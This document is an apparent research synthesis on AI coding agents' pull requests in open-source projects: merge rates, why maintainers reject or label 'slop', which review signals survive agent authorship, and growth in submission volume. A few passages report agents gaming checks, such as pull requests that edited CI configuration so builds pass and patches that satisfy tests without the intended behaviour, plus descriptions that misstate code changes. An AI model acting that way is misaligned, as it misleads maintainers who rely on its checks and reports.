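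### Many authors merge their own agents' work

According to *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), the account that submitted the pull request also merged it in 77.5% of agentic merges in AIDev, compared with 57.6% of human ones. A merge or rejection in AIDev is therefore often not a maintainer's decision about a stranger's work.

The newest data show the same pattern more strongly. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examines public pull requests that developers created with Claude Code in 2026. About two thirds were in the developers' own repositories. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from another account.

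About half of that sample came from people whom GitHub didn't list as owners, members or collaborators of the project. In this group, contributors had merged 94% of the merged pull requests themselves. That requires write access, so most of them must have had a connection to the project that GitHub doesn't show publicly. Studies that use GitHub's public labels to identify outsiders can therefore miscount many insiders as outsiders.

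Who can merge pull requests also affects comparisons between agents and people. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares 1,059 agentic pull requests, nearly all from Devin, with 953 human ones in the same five repositories. Projects merged 41% of the agentic pull requests and 80% of the human ones. But many people merged their own work without anyone's approval, while Devin submits through a bot account. If we count only merges by someone other than the author, the rates are 39% for agents and 35% for people.

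Hua found no clear sign that newer models produce fewer faulty changes. After 1,208 developers switched to a newer Claude model, the share of their pull requests with a failed check rose by 0.3 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +2.0). However, developers may give better models harder tasks. The comparison also covers only the weeks before and after each switch, so it doesn't show how agents in late 2026 compare with those in AIDev.

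### The stated reasons

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 Claude Code pull requests from February to April 2025 with 567 that the same developers had written without it in the same projects. Projects accepted 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones. Since the developers were the same, differences in reputation or write access can't easily explain the gap, but developers may have chosen different tasks for Claude.

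The researchers then read the 92 rejected agentic pull requests and found no explanation for 59. Of the other 33, 11 were rejected because somebody had chosen another solution. Five existed only to trigger automatic checks, three were too large to review and three had become obsolete. Only four were rejected for poor design, needless complexity or bugs. The researchers didn't classify the 51 human rejections, so their study can't show whether people's pull requests were rejected for different reasons.

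Nakashima and colleagues compared 109 rejected human pull requests with 545 rejected agent ones, 109 chosen at random from each of AIDev's five agents. Two people read each discussion and looked for a main reason for the rejection. They found none in 69.0% of the agent cases and 62.4% of the human ones.

The published percentages include these unexplained closures, which makes every stated reason look rare. "Implemented by others" accounts for 9.2% of all agentic rejections and 15.6% of human ones, but 30% and 41% when the unexplained closures are left out. The table below gives the other reasons' shares calculated the same way, along with figures for the agents excluding Devin.

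| Stated reason | People (41 cases) | Five agents (169 cases) | Agents except Devin (114 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implemented by others | 41% | 30% | 35% |
| Obsolete | 15% | 2% | 3% |
| Poor design, bugs or needless complexity | 17% | 7% | 10% |
| Not wanted or no added value | 7% | 6% | 8% |
| Inactivity | 7% | 24% | 5% |
| Experiment, or a test of automatic checks | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| Too large | 0% | 5% | 7% |
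| Other or unclear | 7% | 16% | 18% |

Of the 41 agent pull requests closed for inactivity, 35 were Devin's. Devin can withdraw a pull request automatically, leaving a comment such as "Closing due to inactivity for more than 7 days". An inactive pull request from a person might stay open, so much of the difference in closures for inactivity comes from how Devin works.

Closures for inactivity also make duplicates look less common among agents. If we leave them out for both groups, the share of rejections explained as "implemented by others" rises from 30% to 39% for agents and from 41% to 45% for people. Even the original gap could easily be chance, because only 41 human rejections had explanations. The 95% interval for the human 41% runs from about 28% to 57%.

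The samples are even smaller for individual agents. Excluding unexplained closures, only 19 cases remain for Codex, 19 for Cursor and 21 for Copilot. For Codex, a single rejection changes a reason's share by about five percentage points.

Ehsani and colleagues studied a larger sample of rejected agent pull requests, but had no human group for comparison. Of the 600 they selected, 562 were still available when they read them. No person had meaningfully engaged with 228 of these before they closed. Of the other 334, 43% were duplicates, 30% had failed builds or tests, and 7% were features the project didn't want. The share of duplicates is about the same as in Nakashima and colleagues' human group.

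### How often was the agent at fault?

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) address this question most directly in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* They read 717 pull requests, 353 of them rejected, from repositories with at least 500 stars. They counted a rejection as the agent's failure if checks or tests had failed or a reviewer wrote that the change didn't work. Duplicates, inactivity, test submissions and mistakes such as using the wrong branch counted as workflow reasons.

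| Agent | Agent failure | Workflow reason | No visible reason | Failures as a share of cases with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 54 | 19 | 40 | 74% |
| Devin | 37 | 69 | 47 | 35% |
| GitHub Copilot | 19 | 17 | 21 | 53% |
| Cursor | 15 | 1 | 6 | 94% |
| Claude Code | 1 | 4 | 3 | 20% |
| All | 126 | 110 | 117 | 53% |

Peralta and colleagues emphasise that only 35.7% of the rejections were clear agent failures, and *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites this as evidence that rejections overstate agents' errors. But that reading assumes agents did nothing wrong in any of the 117 unexplained rejections. Among the 236 rejections with a visible reason, agents failed in 126, or 53%. Excluding Devin's pull requests, the share is 68%.

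So the data don't support the claim that agents are seldom at fault, but they don't establish that agents usually are, either. Agent failures would account for 36% of all rejections if none of the unexplained ones involved a failure, and 69% if all of them did. The true share is probably below 53%, because a failed check would have counted as an agent failure even without a comment, so the unexplained rejections lack one of the main signs of faulty code. A reviewer may still have noticed a bug and closed the pull request without saying so.

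These percentages are shares of the rejected pull requests, not of all the agents' work. Projects rejected 37% of the pull requests from which Peralta and colleagues drew their sample. If 36% to 69% of those rejections involved a failure, agents failed in this way in roughly 13% to 25% of the pull requests. Faulty changes that projects merged would raise that share.

The results for individual agents are too uncertain to support a ranking. Cursor's 94% is 15 out of 16, and Claude Code's 20% is one out of five.

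Nakashima and colleagues attributed only 7% of the agents' explained rejections to design, bugs or needless complexity, compared with Peralta and colleagues' 53%. Much of the difference comes from failed checks, for which Nakashima and colleagues had no category. They would probably have marked a pull request as unexplained if a maintainer silently closed it after its tests failed.

Ehsani and colleagues found problems with the code in 133 (40%) of the 334 rejections that had a reason. In 99 of those 133, the problem was a failed build or test. Excluding these 99 cases from both totals lowers the share to 14%.

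A failed check doesn't prove that the agent's code caused the rejection. The maintainer may not have wanted the change anyway, or the check may have failed because of a problem in the project's testing setup. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) counts infrastructure problems among CI failures.

One study of 306 rejected bug fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude found no clear reason for 151 of the rejections. Of the other 155, 34% were closed automatically after inactivity, 12% were replaced by another pull request, 14% failed CI and 11% were incorrect fixes. In another 17%, the agent broke down or reached a usage limit.

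Researchers also differ in how readily they infer a reason. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examines the same kind of pull request, but classifies only 4.0% of cases as closed without an explanation and another 4.6% as closed without any response from a reviewer. Together these make up 8.6%, far below the 49% that Abujadallah and colleagues couldn't explain.

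Agents' code looks worse in the closures that have review comments. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research that used a language model to classify rejected agentic pull requests. Among those with review comments, functional failures were the most common problem. But reviewers may be more likely to comment when they have a specific fault to report, so these pull requests probably aren't representative of those closed without comment.

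### Merges without visible feedback

Peralta and colleagues also read 364 merged pull requests. In 288 of them (79.1%), they found no sign that the agent had revised its work after a reviewer's feedback or that a reviewer had added commits. In 28, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 28 a reviewer added commits. The evidence for the other 20 was unclear.

165 of Codex's 167 merged pull requests had no visible feedback loop, while users or reviewers intervened in 29 of Copilot's 49. Much of the difference may be because Codex users tend to revise in private.

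When a project merges a pull request without visible feedback, a reviewer may have read it carefully and found nothing to correct. In Watanabe and colleagues' study, projects merged 54.9% of accepted Claude Code pull requests and 58.5% of accepted human ones without further changes, so merging the first version is common for both.

But some merges happened too soon after submission for much review. Russo found that 57.7% of merged agentic pull requests in AIDev's subset had been open for less than six minutes. In repositories with both agentic and human pull requests, 9.6% of the agentic ones were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of the human ones.

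Studies of rejected pull requests can't include faults in changes that someone merged without reviewing. If people check some agents' work less carefully, those agents may have fewer pull requests rejected for bugs even if their code has just as many.

### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

Much of AIDev comes from people working on their own projects, so it provides little evidence about unwelcome changes from strangers. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) is more relevant because it started with maintainers' complaints.

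They searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub repositories for pull requests with terms such as "slop" or "AI spam" in the title or a label. Maintainers sometimes add such a term to the title themselves. The search found 1,959 pull requests. One researcher read them and removed 173 false matches, leaving 1,786.

This method finds only pull requests that someone marked with one of the chosen terms. It would miss closures like Neil's unless he had also changed the title or added a label. Maintainers usually can't prove how somebody wrote the code, so the collection may also include poor work by people who didn't use AI.

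The number of flagged pull requests opened each month rose from 13 in September 2025 to 50 in October and 62 in January 2026. It was 342 in May, 327 in June and 335 in July, when the data end. Raskin and colleagues acknowledge that part of the increase may come from maintainers adopting the word "slop".

Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any flagged pull requests, and half of those had fewer than five. Two Python projects accounted for 42% of all flagged pull requests. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for machine-learning models, had 454, and Click, a library for building command-line programs, had 291. These projects may attract more slop than others, label it more consistently, or both.

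The pull requests came from 1,074 accounts, most of which had sent only one. The pull requests were typically small, with medians of one commit, two changed files and 33 added lines. Only 11 were merged, and the unmerged ones typically closed within about six and a half hours.

Two thirds of the flagged pull requests (66.6%) linked to an issue, so slop isn't always unsolicited in the strict sense. But maintainers didn't necessarily want these contributions. They may still have been discussing what to do, or have assigned the work to somebody else. Some of the issues had already been fixed.

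Contributors disclosed using AI in 13.9% of cases, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. Some of the others may not have used AI, so we can't assume they all concealed it. Only 4.1% protested the label or closure, but this is weak evidence that the maintainers were right, because someone with no other tie to the project may have left without objecting.

### What maintainers objected to

Raskin and colleagues recorded the reasons that maintainers and bots gave for rejections, sometimes several for one pull request. Grouping their detailed categories and leaving out unexplained cases gives 1,321 reasons.

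| Reason given | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, inconsistent or senseless changes | 317 | 24% |
| Violation of an AI policy or contribution guidelines | 308 | 23% |
| Signs of AI, the sender's profile, or opposition to AI | 281 | 21% |
| Pointless, speculative or trivial work, or someone else's issue | 159 | 12% |
| Duplicate, already fixed or replaced | 106 | 8% |
| Not enough evidence of testing | 77 | 6% |
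| Too large or too small | 37 | 3% |
| Other | 36 | 3% |

For 171 rejected pull requests, the only reason maintainers gave was that the pull request looked AI-generated. That suspicion doesn't necessarily mean the change was faulty, though some maintainers may have noticed real problems and not listed them.

Duplicates are much less common here than in the studies of ordinary rejections, perhaps because maintainers don't consider a sensible duplicate slop and close it without adding the label. The table is therefore a better guide to why maintainers called something slop than to why they reject agents' work in general.

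The largest category in Raskin and colleagues' table is "unspecified", with 439 pull requests, or about 25% of the 1,779 they could still read. They nevertheless write that most of the pull requests were closed or marked without a reason.

The table also seems to omit some unexplained cases. It lists 296 stated reasons and 339 unspecified cases for Transformers and Click together, but the two projects had about 740 pull requests. Even if each stated reason belonged to a different pull request, at least 440 pull requests must have had no stated reason. Adding the 100 unspecified cases from other projects brings the total to about 540, or 30%. The true number could be higher because some pull requests had several reasons, but the table doesn't show that most had none.

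Outside Transformers and Click, only about 10% of rejections had no stated reason. Maintainers of those two projects, which had the most slop, explained their rejections least often. Fatigue could explain this, as could a policy of not replying.

### Which reasons are new?

Duplicates account for 41% of the explained human rejections in Nakashima and colleagues' sample, and for 30% to 43% of the agentic ones in the two larger samples. But some agentic duplicates may have a different cause, because a developer can ask an agent for several versions of a change, keep one and close the rest. Ehsani and colleagues quote someone who closed a pull request because another had combined all the related changes, which counts as a duplicate even if nobody failed to coordinate.

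Projects also reject work they don't want. In Nakashima and colleagues' sample, this was the reason for 6% of agents' explained rejections and 7% of people's. The older studies of people found higher shares, up to 31% among those who had never had a change accepted. The agents' figure is probably low because so many of the agents work for people who already know what the project needs. Complaints about pointless, speculative or trivial work were more common among the slop pull requests.

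Oversized changes are probably more frequent with agents, but they aren't new. Nakashima and colleagues found eight oversized changes among the agents, seven of them from Claude Code, and none among people. Even if people had the same rate as agents, the chance of finding none in the 41 human cases would be about one in seven. Watanabe and colleagues provide better evidence because they examined the changes themselves. Claude Code pull requests initially added a median of 48 lines, compared with 24 for the same developers' other work. About 40% of the merged Claude Code pull requests they classified had more than one purpose, compared with 12% of the human ones.

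Experiments also seem more common with agents. One developer wrote that a pull request was "Just an experiment to see how copilot would handle this." The developer had always planned to close it, so its rejection isn't evidence about the quality of the code. Such experiments do little harm in a developer's own repository, but Raskin and colleagues found people trying out AI tools on other people's projects too.

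Some reasons for rejection could hardly have applied before coding agents. A reviewer can now lose contact with the author because a Devin session has ended, or refuse a change because nobody has checked what the agent wrote. Abujadallah and colleagues found 26 rejected bug fixes in which the agent had broken down or hit a usage limit. Nakashima and colleagues found explicit distrust of AI-generated code in only one of 545 rejected agent pull requests.

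Raskin and colleagues also describe pull requests that edited or removed the project's CI configuration so that the build would pass. They count these among 122 changes that made no sense to maintainers, but don't give a separate number for them. A person could do this too, although the older studies don't list it among the main reasons for rejection. A maintainer who sees only that the build passed could easily miss the edit.

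## Which signs of a good contribution still work when an agent wrote it?

An agent can produce a passing build and most other review signals without the care or understanding they used to require. The most reliable signs are now those a maintainer can check independently, such as a bug they can reproduce, and those that come from the project itself, such as a maintainer's agreement that the project wants the change.

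| Signal | Can an agent produce it without the quality behind it? | What it is still good for |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent description | Yes, easily | Saves reading time if it is accurate |
| Linked issue | Yes | Informative if a maintainer has agreed there to this change |
| New tests | Yes | Informative if they fail on the old code for the right reason |
| Passing CI | Often | Rules out the faults that the project's tests cover |
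| Small scope | Yes | Makes the change cheaper to check |
| Quick replies | Yes | Specific answers help the maintainer judge the code |
| Track record | Partly, but it takes time | Helps predict whether the sender will deal with later problems |
| Evidence of real use | Yes, unless the maintainer checks it | The best sign that the change matters to someone |

Several of these signals are now useful mainly for spotting weak contributions. A vague description still counts against a change, but a clear one hardly counts in its favour, because an agent can write it in seconds.

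### What reviewers say they look for

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports a survey of 239 reviewers in 31 countries. The researchers recruited them by emailing developers from open-source projects and posting on LinkedIn. Of the reviewers, 78.2% had reviewed at least 10 pull requests that they believed AI had largely written.

In the survey, reviewers said how likely they were, when a change passed CI, to accept it without asking for more explanation. They answered for eight kinds of change, first assuming that a person had written the change and then that AI had.

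| Kind of change | Likely to accept if human-written | Likely to accept if AI-written | Rated the AI-written change lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clean-up | 86.2% | 73.6% | 40.2% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% | 50.2% |
| Tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% | 33.9% |
| Refactoring | 52.3% | 19.7% | 61.1% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% | 54.0% |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% | 49.0% |
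| Login and other security code | 8.4% | 5.4% | 17.2% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% | 39.7% |

Refactoring shows the largest drop, probably because reviewers normally trust the author's claim that behaviour hasn't changed, which CI can confirm only where tests exist. For security code, reviewers wanted an explanation whoever had written it, so their willingness to accept it without one was already low and couldn't drop much further.

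These gaps are upper bounds on the effect of AI authorship. The question about AI always came second, which encouraged respondents to compare it with the first, and it specifically mentioned *human* explanation. Respondents also chose to take part, and the attitudes they reported may not match what they do with a real pull request.

Reviewers could also select the conditions they apply before reviewing an AI-written change in detail. Among them, 66.5% wanted CI or tests to pass first, 56.9% wanted a clear description, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19.2% said they applied the same criteria to everyone.

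The most common reason for postponing or skipping a review was a vague or generic AI-written description (64.9%). Other reasons were very large changes not split into parts and behaviour changes without tests (51.0% each), unfamiliar code with no explanation (46.4%), failed CI checks that nobody had tried to fix (39.7%), and unanswered comments from earlier reviews (33.9%).

Reviewers rated ten signs of credibility for a newcomer's AI-written change. The figures below are the shares of reviewers who called each sign highly or extremely influential.

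| Sign | Share |
|---|---|
| Professional response to first feedback | 82.4% |
| Testing evidence beyond "it works for me" | 81.2% |
| Appropriate scope | 77.8% |
| Response to CI failures or bot comments | 71.5% |
| Active GitHub profile | 23.4% |
| Stated intention to keep contributing | 21.3% |

Reviewers say they care much more about what a newcomer does in the current pull request than about the newcomer's profile. If they suspected that a drive-by contribution was AI-assisted, 55.6% said they would ask the sender to show that they understood it before reviewing it. 12.6% said they would close a pull request because it looked like unmodified AI output. The researchers acknowledge that reviewers may be describing themselves as more patient than they are.

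### Descriptions and linked issues

Maintainers used to treat a clear description as a sign that the sender had thought about the change. It is no longer a reliable sign when the same agent wrote both the code and the description. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) warns that agents could produce misleading explanations at scale if nobody checks them.

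*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents described individual commits better than people did, but people were better at summarising a whole pull request. It used language models to score how closely the texts matched in meaning, so a description could score high and still leave out a serious side effect.

A maintainer can still compare the description with the changed lines. In the earlier HTTP library example, the description mentioned only retries, but the patch also reworded the log messages. A mismatch like that is a reason to ask questions, whether a person or an agent wrote the text.

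A linked issue is also easy to supply, because an agent can search a project's issue list for something to work on. Two thirds of the pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop had such a link. In the survey, 38.1% of reviewers would ask a suspected drive-by contributor to join the issue discussion first. An agent can post comments there too, so the useful evidence is a maintainer's reply, such as "yes, we'd take a fix that does this".

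### How many patches that pass the tests could a project merge?

Passing CI is a weaker sign than it looks, even if the agent hasn't touched the CI configuration. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by asking maintainers to review 296 agent-written patches. The patches were for real issues in three Python projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 wrote them, and 265 of the patches had passed SWE-bench's tests.

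Four active maintainers of these projects decided whether they would merge each patch, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They also judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those. To allow for disagreement between reviewers, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would have an adjusted score of 50%.

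After this adjustment, maintainers would still have refused roughly half of the agents' test-passing patches. Some were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the problem in the issue. The mix of problems varied by model. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than the Claude models', and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

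The set-up was unfair to the agents because they had only one attempt and couldn't respond to feedback, but it also helped them because the maintainers ignored missing tests. METR doesn't interpret the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do.

An earlier, smaller METR study, *Research Update* (2025), found a similar gap. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff examined 15 of the patches and considered none ready to merge. Four had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each. The original maintainers needed an average of 1.3 hours per task, so the patches could still have saved work for someone willing to finish them.

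*SWE-Milestone* (2026) describes an example of this in a compiler. An agent's patch removed an interface that the specification required. The tests still passed because a fallback elsewhere happened to catch the resulting error, but the missing interface would have obstructed later work.

These results don't show how often the latest agents produce mergeable code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write 150 tasks, with criteria for what they would merge. A patch scores zero if it fails any essential criterion, and otherwise earns points for quality. Automated tests and language models grade the patches.

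In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send every warning through a new function. For longer warnings, it sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The output was the same, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, the remaining lines of longer warnings would still print in the original place.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 34.3% on the 100 hardest. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports 29.3% for Claude Fable 5, against the same 13.4% for Opus 4.8. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on a revised version of the 100 tasks, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main*. This score is harder to compare with the earlier ones because the revised version gives zero to runs flagged for unfair use of the internet,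 as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains. The scores also combine several criteria, so 54.6% doesn't mean that 54.6% of the patches were mergeable. Still, agents have improved enough that METR's "roughly half" is probably too pessimistic for those of late 2026.

All of these studies gave the agent a described task, so they don't cover whether the project wants a change it didn't request.

### When a test is worth something

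Agents write tests readily, but many of those tests check very little. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files in agentic pull requests and found that 80.2% had weak or no explicit checks on the program's behaviour. Some of these changes don't need checks, because they only prepare data for other tests. But a maintainer who only counts test files will overestimate how thoroughly an agent tested its work.

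*Merged, Not Measured* measured 30 merged performance fixes by agents and found that 18 delivered the improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made things slower. It also found that, of 28 fixes with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the unfixed code. Such a test can show that a performance fix hasn't changed the program's results, but it can't show that the program is faster. For that, the maintainer needs a measurement to run before and after the change.

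For a bug fix, the maintainer can check that the new test fails on the old code. Lu and colleagues build this check into FrontierCode, and some reviewers in the survey asked for the same evidence.

The check is much less useful for a new feature. A test of the HTTP library's `retries` option would fail on the old code because the option didn't exist, whether or not anyone needed it. An agent can also mistake intended behaviour for a bug and write a test that expects the wrong result. The maintainer therefore has to confirm that the documentation or an earlier decision supports the result the test expects.

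One reviewer said they had stopped skimming new tests because AI-written ones often check nothing meaningful while making coverage look perfect. Survey respondents were also asked for one guideline that teams should change. In a third of the 171 usable answers, they proposed matching the evidence to the kind of change, for example a benchmark for a claim about speed.

### Small changes

A patch's small size is a weak sign of careful work, because agents can produce short patches too, and the pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop were typically small. Small changes are still easier to check for edits that don't belong.

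Automatic checks can help with this, but only for some patches. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) tests a way of finding unneeded edits by undoing a patch's edits one at a time and rerunning the agent's own tests. If the tests still pass without an edit, it may be unnecessary. Of 6,724 patches, 3,777 had no usable test command, and another 450 had tests that didn't pass reliably on the finished patch. Many of the rest contained only one unit of code, which left nothing to trim. The method could check only 1,027 patches, about 15%, for unneeded edits.

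An edit may be necessary even if the tests still pass without it, because the tests may not cover what it does. If an agent added a check for an unusual input but never tested that input, removing the check would look harmless.

### Replies and evidence of real use

Reviewers ranked a professional response to feedback above every other sign, but the survey didn't test whether such responses identify good changes. The researchers argue that responding well is hard without understanding the change. A sender can now paste the maintainer's question into an agent and post its answer a minute later, so the reply may show only that the agent understood the change.

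An agent's answer can still help the maintainer judge the code. In the retry example, a working test showing that an order arrives only once is useful evidence whoever wrote it. But to judge upkeep, the maintainer needs to know whether a person understands the change and could fix it next year, and the answer no longer shows that.

Replies also affect how much help reviewers want to give. In 57.0% of the 128 usable answers about unequal effort, reviewers said they put more into a review when the contributor had visibly made an effort. One wrote, "If they show that care, I will show similar care." In 45.3% of the answers, reviewers described reviewing changes that seemed to come straight from a prompt as closer to an audit than a collaboration.

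Questions about the sender's own experience are harder to delegate to an agent. A maintainer can ask which version the sender was using, what they were trying to do and what error they saw. An agent could invent plausible answers, so these details are useful mainly when the maintainer can check them, for instance by reproducing the failure with the same version and settings.

Reproducing a failure shows that the bug exists, but not that it has affected anyone. An agent can search code and find a bug that appears only with input no user would enter. Independent reports from several users are better evidence that a fix is worth reviewing and maintaining. Such reports matter less for a serious security flaw, because a maintainer wouldn't want to wait for them.

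### Track record

A track record takes longer to fake than a description, but it is harder to interpret when agents write the code. A contributor may have written five earlier pull requests themselves and used an agent for the sixth, or they may have switched agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that, on several measures, code quality and later maintenance differed more between agents than between agents and people, so good results with one agent are weak evidence of how a contributor's work with another will turn out.

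Reviewers say they have adjusted for this. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers how they judge human-written and AI-written pull requests. For AI-written changes, reviewers said they put less weight on the author's track record and familiarity with that part of the code, and more on the expertise of the person who prompted the AI. These answers apparently come from the same 239 reviewers as the survey above, so they aren't independent confirmation of it.

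A contributor's track record still helps predict whether they will maintain what they submit. But maintainers can learn more from how often the contributor came back to fix their earlier changes, with or without an agent's help, than from how many of their pull requests were merged, because agents make it easy to accumulate small, harmless changes.

Even a long record can't rule out bad intentions. In 2024, developers discovered that someone had patiently earned a trusted position in xz, a widely used compression project, and then abused it. Maintainers therefore need to review changes to sensitive code even when they know the contributor well.

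### Should the sender matter at all?

Some reviewers think maintainers should judge code by its content, whoever or whatever wrote it. In the survey's answers about unequal effort, 17.2% took roughly this position. One wrote that if the sender had understood and checked the change, "it does not matter who typed it".

Experiments give this view some support. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) showed reviewers the same code with different labels for the author's seniority and use of AI. The AI label didn't bias their ratings of the code or the author's competence, but the seniority label affected both. Since the code was identical, attention to the author made reviewers judge it less accurately.

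Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a change to a piece of code. Labelling the change as human-written or AI-written had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. In an older experiment, 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when they were labelled as machine-written.

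These results seem to conflict with the survey, in which 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less. But the experiments changed only a label, while the surveyed reviewers may have pictured pull requests with no clear owner or explanation. Some may also be less suspicious of AI in practice than they think.

The main objection to judging contributions by content alone is that maintainers don't have time to do it for every submission. METR's studies show that passing tests isn't enough, so a reviewer has to spend time thinking through the change. Rahman and colleagues report that 55.2% of reviewers said working through the critical cases themselves would be enough evidence to approve an AI-written change, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one.

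Some checks of content are quick, though. In a made-up example, 20 unrequested bug fixes arrive, and a full review of each takes half an hour, ten hours in total. Running each new test on the old code takes three minutes, one hour for all 20. If that leaves eight fixes to review, the total falls to five hours. The maintainer would lose any good fixes that came without a suitable test, but this screening doesn't require guessing who or what wrote the code.

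The content of a change also can't show who will maintain it after the project merges it. A maintainer who judges the code without considering its author may still need to know this. Unclear ownership was a reason for 29.3% of reviewers to pause the review of an AI-written change, twice the share for a human-written one.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) instead proposes replacing human reviewers with coding agents to relieve people of the work of reviewing. Part of its evidence is agents' progress on SWE-bench, but METR found that benchmark's scoring too lenient. Agents could still do some of the work. In the survey, 18 reviewers already used AI to catch common problems or sort submissions before a person looked at them.

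FrontierCode suggests that language models can also help judge whether code follows a project's conventions, provided the maintainers explain what they want. Its contributors spent more than 40 hours on each task, including writing and testing the criteria. Maintainers usually haven't written criteria that specific for an AI reviewer to apply to an unrequested change.

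## Which review practices fail when agents send many changes?

Good criteria only help with changes a maintainer has time to read. When agents send many changes, the first practices to fail are those that give every sender the same attention, such as reviewing everything, explaining every refusal and taking submissions in order. They fail where pull requests arrive faster than maintainers can review them. This has happened in some projects, but the average rise in pull requests in 2025 was small.

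### How many more pull requests are there?

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) measured the rise across 294 popular repositories picked from a directory of projects with issues for newcomers. Its dataset contains 1,224,374 pull requests and 822,133 issues from January 2023 to December 2025.

The estimate comes from a forecasting method called Bayesian structural time series. The model uses data from 2023 and 2024 to estimate how many pull requests arrive in a typical week and how much that number varies. It then forecasts each week of 2025 as if nothing had changed. The estimated effect is the gap between the forecast and the actual number. Across all the repositories, the forecast was about 7,650 pull requests a week, and the actual number was about 520 higher.

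| Compared with the forecast for 2025 | Everyone | Recurring contributors | One-time contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per week | +520 (+6.80%) | +497 (+6.91%) | +25 (+5.84%) |
| Share merged | −1.06% | −3.45% | −18.18% |

The percentages are relative to the forecast. For one-time contributors, who sent exactly one pull request or issue to a repository, the share of pull requests merged fell by about nine percentage points, from roughly 50% to roughly 40%.

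The 520 extra pull requests a week average fewer than two per repository, and those from one-time contributors average about one per repository every 12 weeks. Projects therefore received only slightly more changes from one-time contributors than expected, but accepted them much less often.

About 95% of the extra pull requests came from recurring contributors. The projects didn't necessarily know these contributors, because a stranger who sends ten pull requests in a day and never returns also counts as recurring.

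The merge figures don't quite fit together. The overall fall is smaller than the fall in either group, which couldn't happen with a simple average when the groups' shares of the pull requests had barely changed. The researchers fitted a separate forecast to each series, so the results needn't add up, but the overall figure of 1.06% is too small to rely on much.

### What the forecast can't show

The study has no comparison group because the researchers knew of no similar set of projects that AI had left untouched. The estimated effect therefore includes anything else that changed in 2025, such as growth in GitHub's user base. The researchers also couldn't see which contributors used AI.

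They checked the method by pretending the change had happened in January 2024. The model showed no significant effect on pull requests at that date, which is reassuring, but it did show one on issues. The number of issues must already have been changing before 2025, so its 8% fall that year is weak evidence about AI.

The cut-off is also crude. Coding agents spread gradually, so a yearly average mixes months when few people used them with months when many did.

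The researchers probably missed part of the load because of what they excluded. They removed accounts with "bot" markers in their names, which excludes agents that submit through their own bot accounts. They also left out archived repositories and those that had turned off pull requests or issues, some of which may have been the worst affected.

The biggest limitation in late 2026 is that the repository data end in December 2025. *Agentic Much* (2026) estimates that 22–29% of the 128,018 GitHub projects it covers had adopted coding agents by 21 February 2026. Basil's Workshop's *Ninety Million Pull Requests* describes an update in which GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, attributed the growing load on the site to agents. According to that account, the growth accelerated sharply from mid-December 2025, just as the repository data end.

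GitHub's own totals rose much more steeply, from about 25 million merged pull requests a month in January 2023 to more than 90 million a month in 2026, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. Most of the increase is recent, since the 2025 monthly average in GitHub's *Octoverse* was 43.2 million, up 23% on the year before.

But these totals count merges across the whole site, including those in developers' own repositories. Someone with write access accepted every merged change, so the totals don't show how many unwanted changes reached open-source maintainers.

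The best evidence about maintainers' workload in late 2026 is a survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. According to the Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, 59% of maintainers reported more contributions since the rise of generative AI. Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were AI slop.

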